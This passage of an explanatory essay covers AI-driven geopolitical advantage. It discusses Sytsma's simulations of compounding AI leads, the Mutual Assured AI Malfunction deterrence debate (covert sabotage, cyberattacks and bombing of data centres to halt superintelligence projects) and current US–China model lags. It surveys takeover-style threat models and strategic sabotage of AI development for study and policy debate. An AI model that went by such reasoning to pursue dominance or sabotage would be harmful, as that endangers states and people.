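Copying and imitation shrink the two gaps at the rates a and b. The constants β and ρ measure how strongly each gap feeds the other. When a and b are positive, a small lead grows if β × ρ is larger than a × b, and fades if it is smaller. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and b are both 0.2 while β and ρ are both 0.9. The lead grows because β × ρ is 0.81 and a × b is only 0.04. In another, a and b are both 0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The lead disappears because β × ρ is 0.005 and a × b is 0.0625. If better AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, a becomes negative and the quality gap grows by itself.

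Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about a fifth, the blocs converged. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

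In this model, the length of a head start mattered less than whether the lead compounded. When investment responded quickly to opportunities, a three-month head start led to a 100-fold gap in 46% of runs, and a two-year head start did so in 62%. This is a reason to doubt that any fixed number of months would be decisive.

But the high percentages depend heavily on the ranges. In 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, better AI fed directly into further progress. Sytsma sampled the value controlling this effect uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five runs in eight assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start. Roughly 78% of those runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. At the same rates, if only one run in ten had assumed self-reinforcing progress, about 13% of all runs would have reached a 100-fold gap instead of half. The simulations can estimate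 the effects of self-reinforcing progress but not its likelihood.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. In one response, the follower restricted the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion. At full strength, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-reinforcing progress but only 12% of cases with it. Responding earlier helped more than responding more forcefully. In the report's online summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to reach the 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, so the follower would usually have some time to react.

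The summary includes the caveat that the model measures income, not military power. The model also leaves out alliances, so a third country can't join the weaker side.

### Threatening to sabotage the leader

Rivals who expect a lead to become decisive have a reason to attack before it does. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state trying to build AI far beyond human ability should expect other states to disable the project, first with covert sabotage and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They expect this threat to deter states from trying, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

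As with a nuclear second strike, a weaker rival could carry out this threat without a coalition if it could reach the leader's computers. The sabotage would come when the leader was close to success.

The most detailed criticism is *Refining MAIM* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants states to stop the development of such AI much earlier. The paper accepts that rivals will respond but doubts that their threats would deter anyone. Deterrence needs a clear line, and rivals must be able to see when someone crosses it. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human help, which he thinks would take months to produce a decisive result. But AI takes over research gradually, and foreign spies would have to recognise from outside when the line had been crossed. Inspections would help, but states would probably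 agree to them only under threat, and the threat isn't believable until someone can inspect.

MIRI also argues that sabotage only delays a project. Engineers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. When the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects in war games, both usually continued at a slower pace. If sabotage would only delay its project, a determined state may accept that risk for a chance to control the world.

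Delaying an AI project is more useful than MIRI allows if the aim is to stop one country from dominating the others. If the leader is four months ahead and its rival destroys a data centre that takes a year to replace, the leader falls eight months behind. It could then do the same to its rival, and the two might keep damaging each other's projects for years with neither far ahead. MIRI would still object to this outcome, because it fears that AI far beyond human ability would be disastrous whoever built it.

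How stable this would be depends partly on defences. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side must be able to see what the other is doing and sabotage it, and that states could deliberately improve both abilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack or infiltrate, states could stop them only by threatening missile strikes, which would be far more dangerous, especially between nuclear powers. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that great powers would probably make such threats anyway, so the useful work is to make the threats more stable.

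### The leads that exist now

Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Anyone can download and run an open model. People sometimes treat this figure as the American lead over China because many of the best open models come from Chinese companies, while the best closed models are American.

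Four months is close to the lower end of Kokotajlo's range, but the lower end applies only if progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. His correction also applies to a four-month lead, which would shrink to a little over a day if AI progress became 100 times faster than it is now and the leading companies kept only the same stock of secret ideas.

A lag between models is also a poor measure of military strength. It measures how long one group of models takes to match another group's test scores, but not how many copies each country can run. If two countries had equally good models but one had ten times as many chips, that country could run ten times as many artificial analysts or hackers. The DeepSeek-R1 model of January 2025 seemed to show that a Chinese company could match American models at much lower cost despite limits on chip exports. According to the summary of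 the RAND report, such efficiency can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in use and computing power. Comparisons of published models also leave out any models that companies or governments have built but not released.

In other ways the lag exaggerates the lead. Armed forces have to test new software, connect it to radios and weapons, and train people to use it, and most take much longer than four months. If one country's model is four months ahead but its army needs three years to adopt it, a rival that needs only six months will have an equivalent model in service more than two years earlier.
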